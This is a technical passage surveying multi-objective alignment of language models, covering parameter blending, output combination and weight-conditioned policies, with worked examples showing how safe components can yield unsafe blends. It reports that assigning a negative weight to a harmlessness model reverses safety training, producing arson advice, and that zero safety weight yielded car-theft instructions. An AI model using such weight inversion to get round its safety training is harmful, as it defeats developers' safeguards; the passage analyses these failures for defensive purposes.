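The Pareto hypothesis holds exactly if each reward also falls off from its peak equally fast in every direction. The best blend for preference weights w then gives model i a share proportional to wᵢηᵢ, where ηᵢ measures how sharply reward i falls off. If helpfulness falls off four times as sharply as harmlessness, the best blend for equal weights is 80% helpfulness model. A user who sets both weights to 0.5 and gets an equal blend therefore does not get the best blend for those weights, even in this favorable case.

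If the sharpness also varies by direction, no single mixing coefficient may be best for all parameters at once, and Rame and colleagues bound the loss. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sharpness in any direction. Suppose each model scores Δ below the other on the other's reward. With equal preference weights, the best blend falls short of the best possible weighted sum by at most:

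(Δ/4) · ( (M − 1)/(M + 1) )²

This is about 3% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. The bound applies to the weighted sum, so it does not limit how much of the shortfall is in safety.

For real networks, the evidence for both hypotheses is experimental. In the language experiments, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with PPO to summarize news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. For summaries, the two reward models scored completeness and faithfulness to the source. The blends scored above the straight line between the two specialized models' scores, as linear mode connectivity predicts, and still did so for news after twice as much training.

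The paper also compares the soups' fronts with those from separate runs on weighted rewards. It defines hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, the reverse of the convention introduced earlier.

| Task | Rewarded soups | Separate runs on weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Neither method is clearly better, and the soups needed only two training runs. But these results are for summaries of 16 to 32 tokens (word pieces), scored on qualities that a reader might reasonably trade off against each other.

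None of the LLaMA experiments tested a harmlessness threshold or a separate harmlessness reward. The assistant task comes closest, since its prompts are from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. However, all four of its reward models score how adequate an answer is in general, so a blend's scores do not show how often it gave harmful answers.

The paper does include a safety reward in an experiment on image generation, which combined two aesthetic rewards with a detector of unsafe images. Training on the combined rewards outperformed the soup. The detector's score tended to improve as image quality fell, so it conflicted with the aesthetic rewards. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups are likely to do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic, because training then moves the models further apart. Helpfulness and harmlessness are antagonistic on the prompts where a safety constraint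 matters.

### What linear mode connectivity would guarantee

Suppose the safety score is the share of responses that are safe. The helpfulness model scores 0.40, the safety model scores 0.95, and the developer requires 0.90. If a is the safety model's share of the blend, linear mode connectivity guarantees a score of at least:

0.40 · (1 − a) + 0.95 · a = 0.40 + 0.55a

This reaches 0.90 at a ≈ 0.909, so even if the hypothesis is true, it guarantees the required safety score only for blends in which the safety model's share is at least 0.91. Other blends may be safe, but the developer would have to test them. Under the quadratic assumption, the safety score would be 0.95 − 0.55(1 − a)², and a share of 0.70 would be enough.

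If both models met the threshold, linear mode connectivity would guarantee that every blend did too. Constraining every ingredient, which the section on safe regions discusses, relies on this idea. Rame and colleagues similarly propose that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the boundaries of personalization. That works only if blends do not score lower than the worst of their ingredients.

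### Two safe models with an unsafe blend

In a constructed example, a prompt has three possible answers, two harmless (A and B) and one harmful. Each of two models has one adjustable score per answer, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The blend averages the two models' logits.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Harmful answer |
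|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97.99% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 0.01% | 97.99% | 2% |
| Equal blend | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Averaging the two models' logits is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for each answer, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, this gives √(0.9799 × 0.0001), or about 0.0099, for each of A and B, and √(0.02 × 0.02), or 0.02, for the harmful answer. These three values sum to 0.0398, so rescaling raises the harmful answer's probability from 2% to 50%.

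The harmful answer is the blend's most likely output because each model gives the other's most likely answer a far lower probability than the harmful one. This could happen if model 1 had learned to be brief and refused in one line, while model 2 had learned to be thorough and gave a long warning. A harmful answer of medium length would then be the second most likely answer for both.

If at most 5% of responses may be harmful, both models pass, with 2% each, but a blend fails whenever each model's share is more than about a tenth. When model 2's share is 0.1, 4.9% of responses are harmful, and this rises to 11% at 0.2 and 24% at 0.3. A developer who tests only the two original models would miss the problem. The case also violates linear mode connectivity, because 98% of responses are safe for either model alone but only 50% are safe for an equal blend.

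The same arithmetic applies to some real networks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that if two models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits. If fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, the two are no longer exactly equivalent, and the blended model may be safer or less safe than this arithmetic suggests.

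How far the harmful share can rise depends on how much the models disagree. Before rescaling, the harmful total is at most the larger of the two models' harmful shares. Rescaling then divides it by Z, the sum of all the unscaled numbers, which is 1 if the models agree completely and shrinks as they diverge. An inequality from the proofs of Shi and colleagues shows that Z is at least e^(−C) if KL( π_ref ‖ πᵢ ) is at most C for each model. This gives a limit for each prompt:

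harmful share of the blend ≤ e^C · (largest harmful share of any ingredient)

If C is 0.1, blending can raise a 2% harmful share to at most 2.2%. In the constructed case, where the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, C is about 3.3 and the limit is 53%, close to the actual share of 50%.

Shi and colleagues argue that C should be small in practice because the KL penalty and early stopping keep each model near the reference. But the usual penalty uses KL( πᵢ ‖ π_ref ), which runs in the opposite direction to the divergence in the bound and is only about 1.0 in the constructed case. If a model almost never gives a response that is common under the reference model, the penalty increases only a little, while the divergence in the bound increases a lot. A developer who wants to use the bound therefore has to measure C directly.

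### Combining output probabilities

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, leaves the parameters alone and combines the models' predictions as they write. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The method raises these probabilities to the power of the preference weights, multiplies them, and picks the token with the highest product:

next token = the s that maximizes π₁(s)^w₁ · π₂(s)^w₂ · …

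where each πᵢ(s) is the probability model i gives to the response so far followed by s. All the models have to stay in memory, but they can differ in size and architecture as long as they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

The rule comes from the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty. If training is ideal and all the models share β and a reference model, each πᵢ is proportional to π_ref · exp( rᵢ/β ). Multiplying the powers gives:

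π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … ∝ π_ref · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β )

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. Exact combination over whole responses therefore produces the same model as ideal retraining at those weights, without the reward models or any further training. No equally strong result exists for parameter blending.

This also limits the method, because that model is optimal only for a weighted sum. In the earlier example with a refusal, a partial answer and a harmful answer, a developer could train one model on helpfulness alone and another on harmlessness alone. Combining them exactly would reproduce the table of results for weighted training, including the high share of harmful answers at large helpfulness weights. The unsafe blend of two safe models is also an exact combination. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the harmful answer has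 the highest average of the two implied rewards, so the blend correctly favors it.

Real models introduce further error. Shi and colleagues show that if every model's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, the combination loses at most 2e^C·L relative to the optimum, where C bounds the divergence of both the actual and the ideal models. This bound again applies to the total objective and does not limit the rise in harm. The proof also concerns whole responses, while the method chooses one token at a time without looking ahead, so it may pick a token that has high probability under every model even though no continuation does.

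### Measured harmlessness at different blends

Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of blending on LLaMA 2-7B with separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The models trained on each reward alone had average harmlessness scores of −1.15, 1.62 and 0.45, respectively. The table compares some of the mixed settings with the straight-line average of those three scores, which is the minimum if linear mode connectivity holds.

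| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Straight-line average | Parameter blend | Output combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| One third each | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.92 | −0.84 |

The parameter blends fell below the straight line at seven of the ten mixed settings in the paper, and the output combinations did so at one. If the developer required average harmlessness of at least 0, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would pass under linear mode connectivity, but the actual parameter blend at those weights fails. Some of the shortfalls are small enough to be noise, but they grow as the helpfulness model's share increases, which is also when a safety constraint is most likely to bind.

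At all ten settings, output combination was more harmless and less helpful than the parameter blend. Part of the difference is that the same setting puts the two methods at different points on the trade-off, so a developer who finds a safe setting for one method cannot reuse it for the other. Output combination had the higher weighted total at seven settings and the parameter blend at three. Retraining still did better than output combination when the objectives were harmlessness and humor.

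In another experiment, the team combined three Tülu 2 models whose training had prepared them to different degrees to avoid toxic text. The coding model had learned only from example answers, and 5% of its output on the ToxiGen benchmark was toxic, compared with 0% and 1.1% for two larger models trained on preferences.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general quality) | Toxic output on ToxiGen | Codex@1 coding score |
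|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 5% | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 0% | 26.2 |
| General-quality model | 1.1% | 27.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01% | 21.95 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 0.63% | 35.37 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.58% | 45.12 |

A blend that was three-quarters coding model produced far less toxic text than the 3.9% that a straight-line average would predict. Adding a less well aligned model therefore need not add its failings in proportion to its share of the blend. However, the near-equal blend scored lower on coding than any of the three models in it. Coding isn't a safety measure, but as in the constructed case, the result fell outside the range that tests of the separate models would suggest.

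The formula for combining outputs still works if one weight is negative and another exceeds one, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues used this to reverse the effect of safety training. With a weight of 1 on a helpfulness model and 0 on a harmlessness model, the average harmlessness score was −8.26. It fell to −11.96 at weights of 2 and −1, and to −14.88 at 5 and −4, where the combination gave advice on setting a house on fire. Parameter blends at such settings produced only repeated words. Both models had been through ordinary preference training, and neither was trained to be harmful. A developer who offers output combination therefore has to enforce the range of the weights, because anyone who can give the harmlessness model a negative weight can make the output more harmful.

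### When parameter merging misses the optimum

Shi and colleagues also prove that the best model for a given set of reward weights may not be among the parameter blends. Their example has three responses and three rewards, and each reward is 1 for its own response and 0 for the others. The reference model produces each response with probability 1/3, and β is 1. The best logits for a single reward are 1 for its response and 0 for the other two.

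A small two-layer network can represent each of these three models by setting one parameter in each layer to 1 and the rest to 0. Each logit is the product of a first-layer parameter and a second-layer parameter. Blending the models' parameters in shares a₁, a₂ and a₃ gives each layer the parameters a₁, a₂ and a₃, so the logits become a₁², a₂² and a₃².

With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model's logits must be t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A blend could match them only if its shares were √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Those sum to at least 1.39, but shares must sum to 1, so no blend is optimal.

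The loss in this example is modest. If the user sets the mixing coefficients equal to the preference weights, the blend gives the three responses 27%, 30% and 42% of the time, while the best model gives them 23%, 32% and 45%. The blend therefore gives the first response too often, even though it earns no reward at these weights. If that response were harmful, merging would produce harm more often than weighted training. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, not how often large models fail this way or by how much.

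Blending parameters can also fail for reasons unrelated to how the models behave. Attention layers, which let a language model relate different parts of a text, multiply two matrices called Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But averaging its parameters with those of a normal model cancels much of what the two have in common. When Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one T5-large model, the soup's front dropped noticeably. Combining outputs isn't affected because it depends only on the models' predictions. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs, but the example shows that testing two models' behavior cannot establish that their parameters will blend well.

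Both kinds of blending can fail when the models are trained without a KL penalty or something similar. Each model may then learn only the response its own reward scores highest, so the models contain no information about good compromises. Suppose one reward scores four responses 1, −1, 0 and ½, and the other scores them −1, 1, 0 and ½. The two trained models always give the first and second responses respectively, but the best compromise is the fourth. If the scores of the third and fourth responses were swapped, the trained models would be unchanged and the best compromise would be the third. No method that uses only those two models could find the best compromise in both cases.

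### Later tests of blending

Work from 2025 gives a mixed picture of soups. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, a technical report, trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness models by DPO from each of four starting models and blended their parameters. The report gives average helpfulness (higher is better) and average cost (lower is better) on five sets of prompts. These are the results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts:

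| Starting model | Helpfulness model: helpfulness / cost | Harmlessness model: helpfulness / cost | Soup: helpfulness / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1-7B | 6.31 / −7.86 | 3.93 / −12.43 | 4.11 / −9.55 |
| Llama 3-8B | 5.74 / −7.57 | 3.10 / −10.66 | 4.22 / −8.70 |
| Gemma-2B | 8.16 / −6.44 | 7.81 / −7.18 | 7.99 / −6.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.58 / −6.75 | 7.73 / −9.83 | 8.19 / −7.92 |

Linear mode connectivity fails for the first three, whatever mixing coefficient was used. For Llama 1, the soup's helpfulness fits the hypothesis only if the harmlessness model's share was at least 0.92, but its cost fits only if that share was at most 0.37. The Mistral soup fits the hypothesis for shares up to 0.38.

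In 9 of the 20 combinations of four starting models and five prompt sets, the soup's average cost was worse than that of both its ingredients. The margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.22, and could be due to chance. But if a threshold fell within such a margin, both ingredients would meet it and the soup would not. Because these are averages, they don't show how many individual responses were harmful.

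Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that soups still learn from a single combination of rewards. They train against lower limits instead, as the section on training to a threshold explains.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) also combines objectives during decoding, but the method sets the weights instead of the user. It recalculates them for each block of text to protect the objective that is doing worst. With up to ten objectives drawn from a dataset of values, rights and duties, it consistently achieved a better worst-case reward than fixed equal weights, and took less than 4.5% longer than comparable decoding methods. The worst-case reward still fell as the number of objectives grew. Raising the lowest score is closer to a constraint than a fixed weight is, but the method has no required minimum,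 so it returns the best response it can find even if that response's lowest score is unacceptable.

### Extrapolating beyond the blend

Liu proposes policy extrapolation as a remedy for weak soups. The method begins with a soup of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. It then computes how far each model's parameters moved from the reference model during training, Δ = θ − θ_ref, and adds further multiples of these differences to the soup. The result can be written as:

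θ = θ_ref + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to one in an ordinary soup, but they can sum to more than one with extrapolation. Finding good values requires a search but no further training.

The argument for extrapolation is that each Δ points roughly in the direction training would take to improve its objective, so going further along both should improve both. But this approximation is good only near the starting point, and extrapolation moves away from it. Linear mode connectivity does not justify extrapolation either, because it covers only blends between the models.

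If a network's logits are linear in its parameters, extrapolating to c₁ = c₂ = 1 gives exactly the same model as using equal preference weights with half the β. In the earlier example, halving β made the harmful answer rarer when the weights were equal but more common when all the weight was on helpfulness. Extrapolation can therefore improve both objectives at some settings and make the model more harmful at others.

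The reported gains are large. On Anthropic's prompts, extrapolation with Llama 1 raised helpfulness to 13.59 and lowered cost to −12.67, both better than the soup or either single-objective model achieved. But on prompts from the Vicuna project, extrapolation more than doubled the soup's helpfulness for both Llama models while making average cost slightly worse. With Llama 3, helpfulness rose from 4.69 to 12.78 and cost rose from −15.52 to −14.95. Most users would accept that exchange for ordinary qualities, but it would violate a constraint requiring an average cost of −15 or lower.

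## Training one policy to follow a weight vector

A weight-conditioned policy takes the preference weights as input and trains at many settings, including the intermediate ones, whereas a soup trains only the models it averages. The result is one model for the whole range of trade-offs. That range usually includes zero weight on safety, so part of the training rewards helpful responses no matter how harmful they are.

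### How one model learns many trade-offs

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a set of preference weights w at random.
2. Give w to the model together with a batch of prompts.
3. Update the network parameters to raise the weighted sum of the objectives for that same w.

The procedure therefore maximizes an average over weights as well as over prompts:

maximize E_w [ w₁J₁(π_w) + w₂J₂(π_w) + … ]

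Here π_w is the model's behaviour when it receives the weights w, and J_k is its average reward on objective k minus the KL penalty.

If the network could treat every w separately, the best π_w would be the same optimum as in a separate training run for that w. On the constructed prompt with a refusal, a partial answer and a harmful answer, an ideal conditioned policy with β = 0.1 reproduces every row of the earlier table. Conditioning saves the developer from training a separate policy for each w, but it doesn't change the optimum for any w.

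A real network shares its parameters across all weight settings, so improving its performance at one setting can worsen it at another. Training still favors such a change whenever it raises the average score. Suppose one version of the network scores 0.80 at each of ten settings, while another scores 0.85 at nine and 0.50 at the tenth. The second version averages 0.815, so training favors it even if most users pick the tenth setting.

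### Panacea

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights into the network itself. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original matrices alone and adds a small trainable correction to each. In Panacea the corrected matrix is:

W = W₀ + Σ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + s · Σ w_k p_k q_kᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum has eight learned terms that don't depend on the preference weights w. The second has one learned term per objective, multiplied by that objective's preference weight and a learned scale s. Changing w changes every matrix at once, without retraining. The scale matters because the learned multipliers σᵢ are mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical preference weights. Every fixed scale that Zhong and colleagues tried gave much worse results.

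Panacea's preference weights sum to one and enter each matrix linearly, so the network at any setting is exactly the weighted average of the parameters of the corner networks, where one objective has all the weight. Panacea is in effect a rewarded soup whose component models are trained together, at many blends. If two corner models were safe but their blend was not, training at that blend would penalize the harm, but only in proportion to the safety weight there. As with output combination, whoever runs the model has to reject negative weights.

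Zhong and colleagues prove that training recovers the whole Pareto front for almost every choice of weights if the adapter can reach the best possible total at every setting and the model can represent any distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for an adapter that distinguishes settings by one number per objective in each matrix. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that each setting is on the front, not that it is safe.

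The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the two objectives. With reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 against 517 for soups on Llama 1, and 840 against 519 on Llama 2. On Llama 1, Panacea also beat eleven separately trained models, perhaps because learning one objective helped with the other. With DPO, its advantage was small, at 0.322 against 0.319 on Llama 1 and 0.337 against 0.318 on Llama 2. The DPO scores measure only how often the model ranks two existing responses correctly, so they don't show how harmful its own responses are.

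### COS-DPO

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to DPO in *COS-DPO*. At each step they draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over numbers that sum to one, and minimize the weighted sum of the DPO losses. A small network uses the weights to adjust eight artificial tokens placed before the prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, this single model matched the hypervolume of separately trained models (0.1689 against 0.1687) in about an eleventh of the training time. Ren and colleagues expect Pareto-optimal results only if the model has enough capacity and the front is smooth and convex.

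Weighting DPO losses differs from weighting rewards. If both objectives label the same pair of responses, the best fit to the weighted losses is the weighted average of the two objectives' preference probabilities. Suppose a harmful answer beats a safe one by 6 points on helpfulness and loses by 3 on harmlessness. Equal weights on the rewards favor the harmful answer 82% of the time, while equal weights on the DPO losses favor it 52% of the time. A weight that is safe under one method may therefore be unsafe under the other.

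COS-DPO also lets the user change β after training, by moving the model's scores toward or away from those of the reference model. Whether a weight is safe therefore also depends on β. On the constructed prompt, if a user raised β from 0.1 to 1, no weight would meet the 1% limit.

### One Model for All

He and colleagues write the weights in front of the prompt as plain numbers. They train with eleven pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1. Their algorithm, Multi-Objective Control, combines two goals:

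- Raise the weighted sum of the objectives, using PPO.
- Keep the average rewards close to the weights themselves, with a penalty when the mean squared difference between the two exceeds a tolerance φ.

At each step, the algorithm weights the two objectives by looking for an update that improves both. Computing the weights exactly would require a separate gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. He and colleagues instead minimize an upper bound that needs no extra gradients, so a seven-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU.

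The second goal, though called a constraint, sets a target rather than a minimum level of safety. With a weight of 0 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, the targets for their average rewards are also 0 and 1. If the model averages 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.6 on helpfulness, the mean squared difference from the targets is 0.40. Lowering harmlessness to 0.3 reduces it to 0.125. The penalty can push harmlessness down at this setting, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would ignore it. How bad that is depends on what level of harmlessness the reward model scores as zero.

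He and colleagues tested the method on prompts from Anthropic's helpful-assistant data. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Hypervolume | Agreement with the order of the weights | Average distance between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Model for All | 10.220 | 1.00 | 1.600 |
| Requested scores in the prompt | 9.257 | 0.91 | 1.363 |
| Separate runs on weighted rewards | 9.047 | 1.00 | 1.110 |
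| Rewarded soups | 8.905 | 0.96 | 1.015 |

(The separate runs covered only five weightings and the others eleven, which probably lowers their hypervolume a little.)

The third column is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the outcomes fall in exactly the order of the weights. Users want this when they adjust tone or humor, but for harmlessness it means that lowering the weight reliably shifts the balance away from harmlessness. The last column is likewise higher when the safest and least safe settings are farther apart, and none of the three measures counts harmful responses.

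Who sets the weights also matters. The method proposed by He and colleagues is, in their description, suited to precise control behind the scenes, where a developer could lock the safety weight. But they also suggest adding a module that translates ordinary instructions into weights, in which case a user's phrasing could lower the safety weight. Agnihotri and colleagues object to using weights as an interface at all, because it is unclear what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies.

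### Training where safety has no weight

One of He and colleagues' eleven weightings gives harmlessness no weight at all. Zhong and colleagues draw from the entire range, so the exact corner almost never comes up but settings close to it do. The more objectives there are, the more of the training takes place near zero safety weight. If m weights are drawn uniformly, the chance that the safety weight falls below 0.1 is:

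1 − 0.9^(m−1)

If training samples weight vectors uniformly from the simplex, the weight on safety falls below 0.1 in 10% of samples with two objectives, 34% with five and 61% with ten. A developer who adds objectives for tone, length and humor therefore trains the model more often with almost no weight on safety, unless the sampling corrects for this.

At the corner, where harmlessness has zero weight, a harmful response and a harmless one earn the same reward if they are equally helpful. Any remaining harmlessness has to come from the reference model, through the KL penalty, or from training at other weights, which shapes the same parameters. These sources can preserve little harmlessness, as in the helpfulness run of Li and colleagues, where 61.12% of responses were harmful.

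Zhong and colleagues asked their conditioned model how a car can be stolen. It refused when all the weight was on harmlessness, but when all the weight was on helpfulness, it gave instructions and added advice on keeping a car secure. The paper describes the change as more advice on preventing theft, which understates it because the answer also included instructions for stealing a car. They also observe that the model learns harmlessness early in training and helpfulness later, so a test on an early checkpoint could underestimate how harmful the model's answers later become when helpfulness has all the weight.

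Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, train a separate Llama-2 model for each weighting. The first stage of training uses only 100 examples per model, chosen from the best available data because their reward scores most closely match the weights. When all the weight is on helpfulness, these are responses near the maximum helpfulness score, however harmful they are. Gu and colleagues say the resulting model's answers are very useful but may contain harmful information. The model trained with all the weight on harmlessness refused some malicious prompts.

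Starting from a model with safety training helps, but it does not guarantee safe output. In *FIRM*, Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, using federated learning, in which computers keep their data private and share only trained parameters. When asked about using lethal force against an intruder, the harmlessness-focused model advised against it and suggested calling the police, while the helpfulness-focused model endorsed it before adding cautions. Nourzad and colleagues conclude that even an already aligned model can be steered into unsafe output, and they warn that malicious actors could invert a mechanism for enforcing safety to suppress it instead.

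ParetoHqD and FIRM train a separate model for each weighting, so their examples are evidence about what training produces when all the weight is on helpfulness. Only Zhong and colleagues' example comes from a single policy conditioned on the weights. All three examples are hand-picked, and none comes with a violation rate. The simplest remedy is to remove safety from the adjustable weights, as discussed in the section on safe regions.

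### Between the sampled weights

A developer who trains and tests a model at weights spaced 0.1 apart also needs to know how it behaves at 0.35. In one study, He and colleagues gave their model four random sets of weights that it had not seen in training, and found no obvious loss of performance. The training weights included both extremes, where one reward gets all the weight, so every new setting lay between two familiar ones. This is encouraging for ordinary qualities, but the test compared average rewards, so the model could still exceed a limit on harm at some of those settings.

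Even if two neighbouring weight settings test as safe, the developer can't conclude that the settings between them are safe without knowing how fast the share of harmful responses can change. On the constructed prompt with β = 0.1, even the ideal policy goes from 16% harmful responses at w = 0.6 to 45% at w = 0.7. At its steepest, the share rises by about 3.5 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in w. If the developer knows only that the rate never exceeds this, and measures 0.5% harmful responses at two settings 0.1 apart, the share between them could be as high as 18%. Certifying a 1% limit this way would take tests at about 350 evenly spaced settings, all with 0.5% or less. With three or more objectives, the number of tests grows much faster.

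Zhong and colleagues argue that Panacea's error on new weights shrinks as training samples more of them, whereas a soup's error at intermediate weights has no useful bound. But Panacea's average error can be low even if its error is large in a small part of the range. If the share of harmful responses were 50 percentage points too high across 2% of the range, the average would rise by only one point. Panacea's settings can also produce widely separated outcomes. On Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, its outcomes were less evenly spread than the soup's, even though its hypervolume was much higher.

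### The optimization gap and the geometric gap

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) identifies two recurring reasons why conditioned models fail to cover the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly. The first, the optimization gap, arises during training, when the gradients of the objectives conflict and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented across reward weights. The second, the geometric gap, arises because a weighted sum cannot reach non-convex parts of the front. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough. It evaluates a framework that combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt across tasks, with a way of combining rewards that accounts for the front's shape.

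The earlier result that a weighted sum can reach the whole front assumes that every mixture of policies is available. A trained network is a single policy from a limited family, and no network in that family need match a random mixture of two others. Take three models with these scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
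| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Model B is on the front because neither A nor C dominates it. But for any weights, A or C has a higher weighted sum, so maximizing that sum never selects B. If the developer requires at least 0.6 on both objectives, B is the only acceptable model.

Flipping a coin to choose between A and C for each response would average 0.70 on both objectives, which is better than B. The coin flip is the better policy if safety is the share of safe responses. But if safety is a graded score, the coin flip's average relies on high safety scores on some responses to compensate for low scores on others, so a developer who cares about individual responses might prefer B.

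It is less clear how often real fronts have concave regions. The fronts that Zhong and colleagues measured were smooth and convex. Gu and colleagues also found a convex front in Anthropic's full dataset, and had to construct a subset to get a concave region. Selecting examples from that subset by weighted sum picked none from the concave part. This confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence about ordinary alignment data.

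One way to reach model B is the weighted Tchebycheff function, which Zhong and colleagues also tried. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal score by its weight, and minimizes the largest result. With ideal scores of 1 and equal weights, A and C each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25, while B has 0.175 and wins. But if the safety weight is zero, the safety shortfall vanishes from the calculation and A wins. Closing the geometric gap makes more settings available without ruling any out. (It did not improve hypervolume in Zhong and colleagues' DPO experiments either, where the weighted sum scored slightly higher on both models.)

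### Resolving conflicts between gradients

Other methods address the optimization gap, and many of them build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network parameters improves that objective fastest. MGDA averages the gradients using non-negative shares that sum to one, chosen to make the average as short as possible. If this average has length zero, no small step improves every objective. Otherwise, a small step along it improves them all.

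Suppose a network has two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (2, 0), and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows how fast each objective changes along the combined direction.

| Rule | Shares (helpfulness, safety) | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | +1.40 | −0.10 |
| MGDA | 0.30, 0.70 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| FIRM, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.66, 0.34 | +2.23 | −0.45 |

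When helpfulness and safety have equal weights, the larger helpfulness gradient dominates the update and safety falls. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) fixes this, and Li and colleagues' gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO) applies it to language models so that no objective gets worse.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, this guarantees that average safety never drops below its starting level. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how safe the starting model is, and nearly a third of the responses from Li and colleagues' starting model were harmful. In practice, gradients are also noisy estimates, and Nourzad and colleagues show that small errors can cause large swings in MGDA's shares. They add a term that keeps the shares steadier.

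They then use the same term to express preferences, which can undo the protection. The penalty on each objective's share is inversely proportional to its preference, so a low preference means a large share is penalized heavily. In the last row of the table, safety has a preference of 0.1 and still gets a share of 0.34, but the update lowers safety. The stated preference therefore differs from the effective weight and doesn't limit how much an objective can worsen.

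*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) introduces PAMA, a cheaper method with a proof that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. This is a point where some non-negative shares, not all zero, make the gradients cancel:

c₁∇J₁ + c₂∇J₂ + … = 0

Every Pareto-optimal model satisfies this condition if the objectives are smooth and the parameters are unrestricted, but some models that are not Pareto-optimal also satisfy it. More importantly for safety, a model that maximizes helpfulness alone satisfies it, because its helpfulness gradient is zero and the shares can be 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The definition therefore allows a completely one-sided trade-off, although the paper describes such points as balanced.

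*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) introduces RACO, which trains directly on preference data using a clipped form of conflict-averse gradient descent. It converges to Pareto-critical (stationary) points that respect the user's weights, so its result is less arbitrary than that of plain MGDA, which may end anywhere on the front. However, RACO also follows the user's weights when the safety weight is close to zero.

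These methods mostly aim to produce one well-balanced model. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which brings the geometric approach to DPO, treats steerability as a parallel line of research. A developer could use conflict-aware updates to train a conditioned policy, as He and colleagues do, and would probably get smoother and more reliable steering. The threshold d is still not in the update, so the method cannot detect when a setting crosses it.

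### A good front with no acceptable setting

A Pareto front can score well even if it contains no setting that a developer may deploy. Suppose two steerable models each offer two settings, scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and safety, and the developer requires a safety score of at least 0.95.

| Model | Settings (helpfulness, safety) | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Settings that meet the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
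| First | (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | 0.65 | None |
| Second | (0.6, 0.95) and (0.5, 0.97) | 0.58 | Both |

The first model's setting at (0.9, 0.5) covers an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its other setting adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, for a hypervolume of 0.65. The second model's settings contribute 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, for a hypervolume of 0.58. The first model's settings are also farther apart, and both models follow the order of the weights perfectly, but only the second model is usable.

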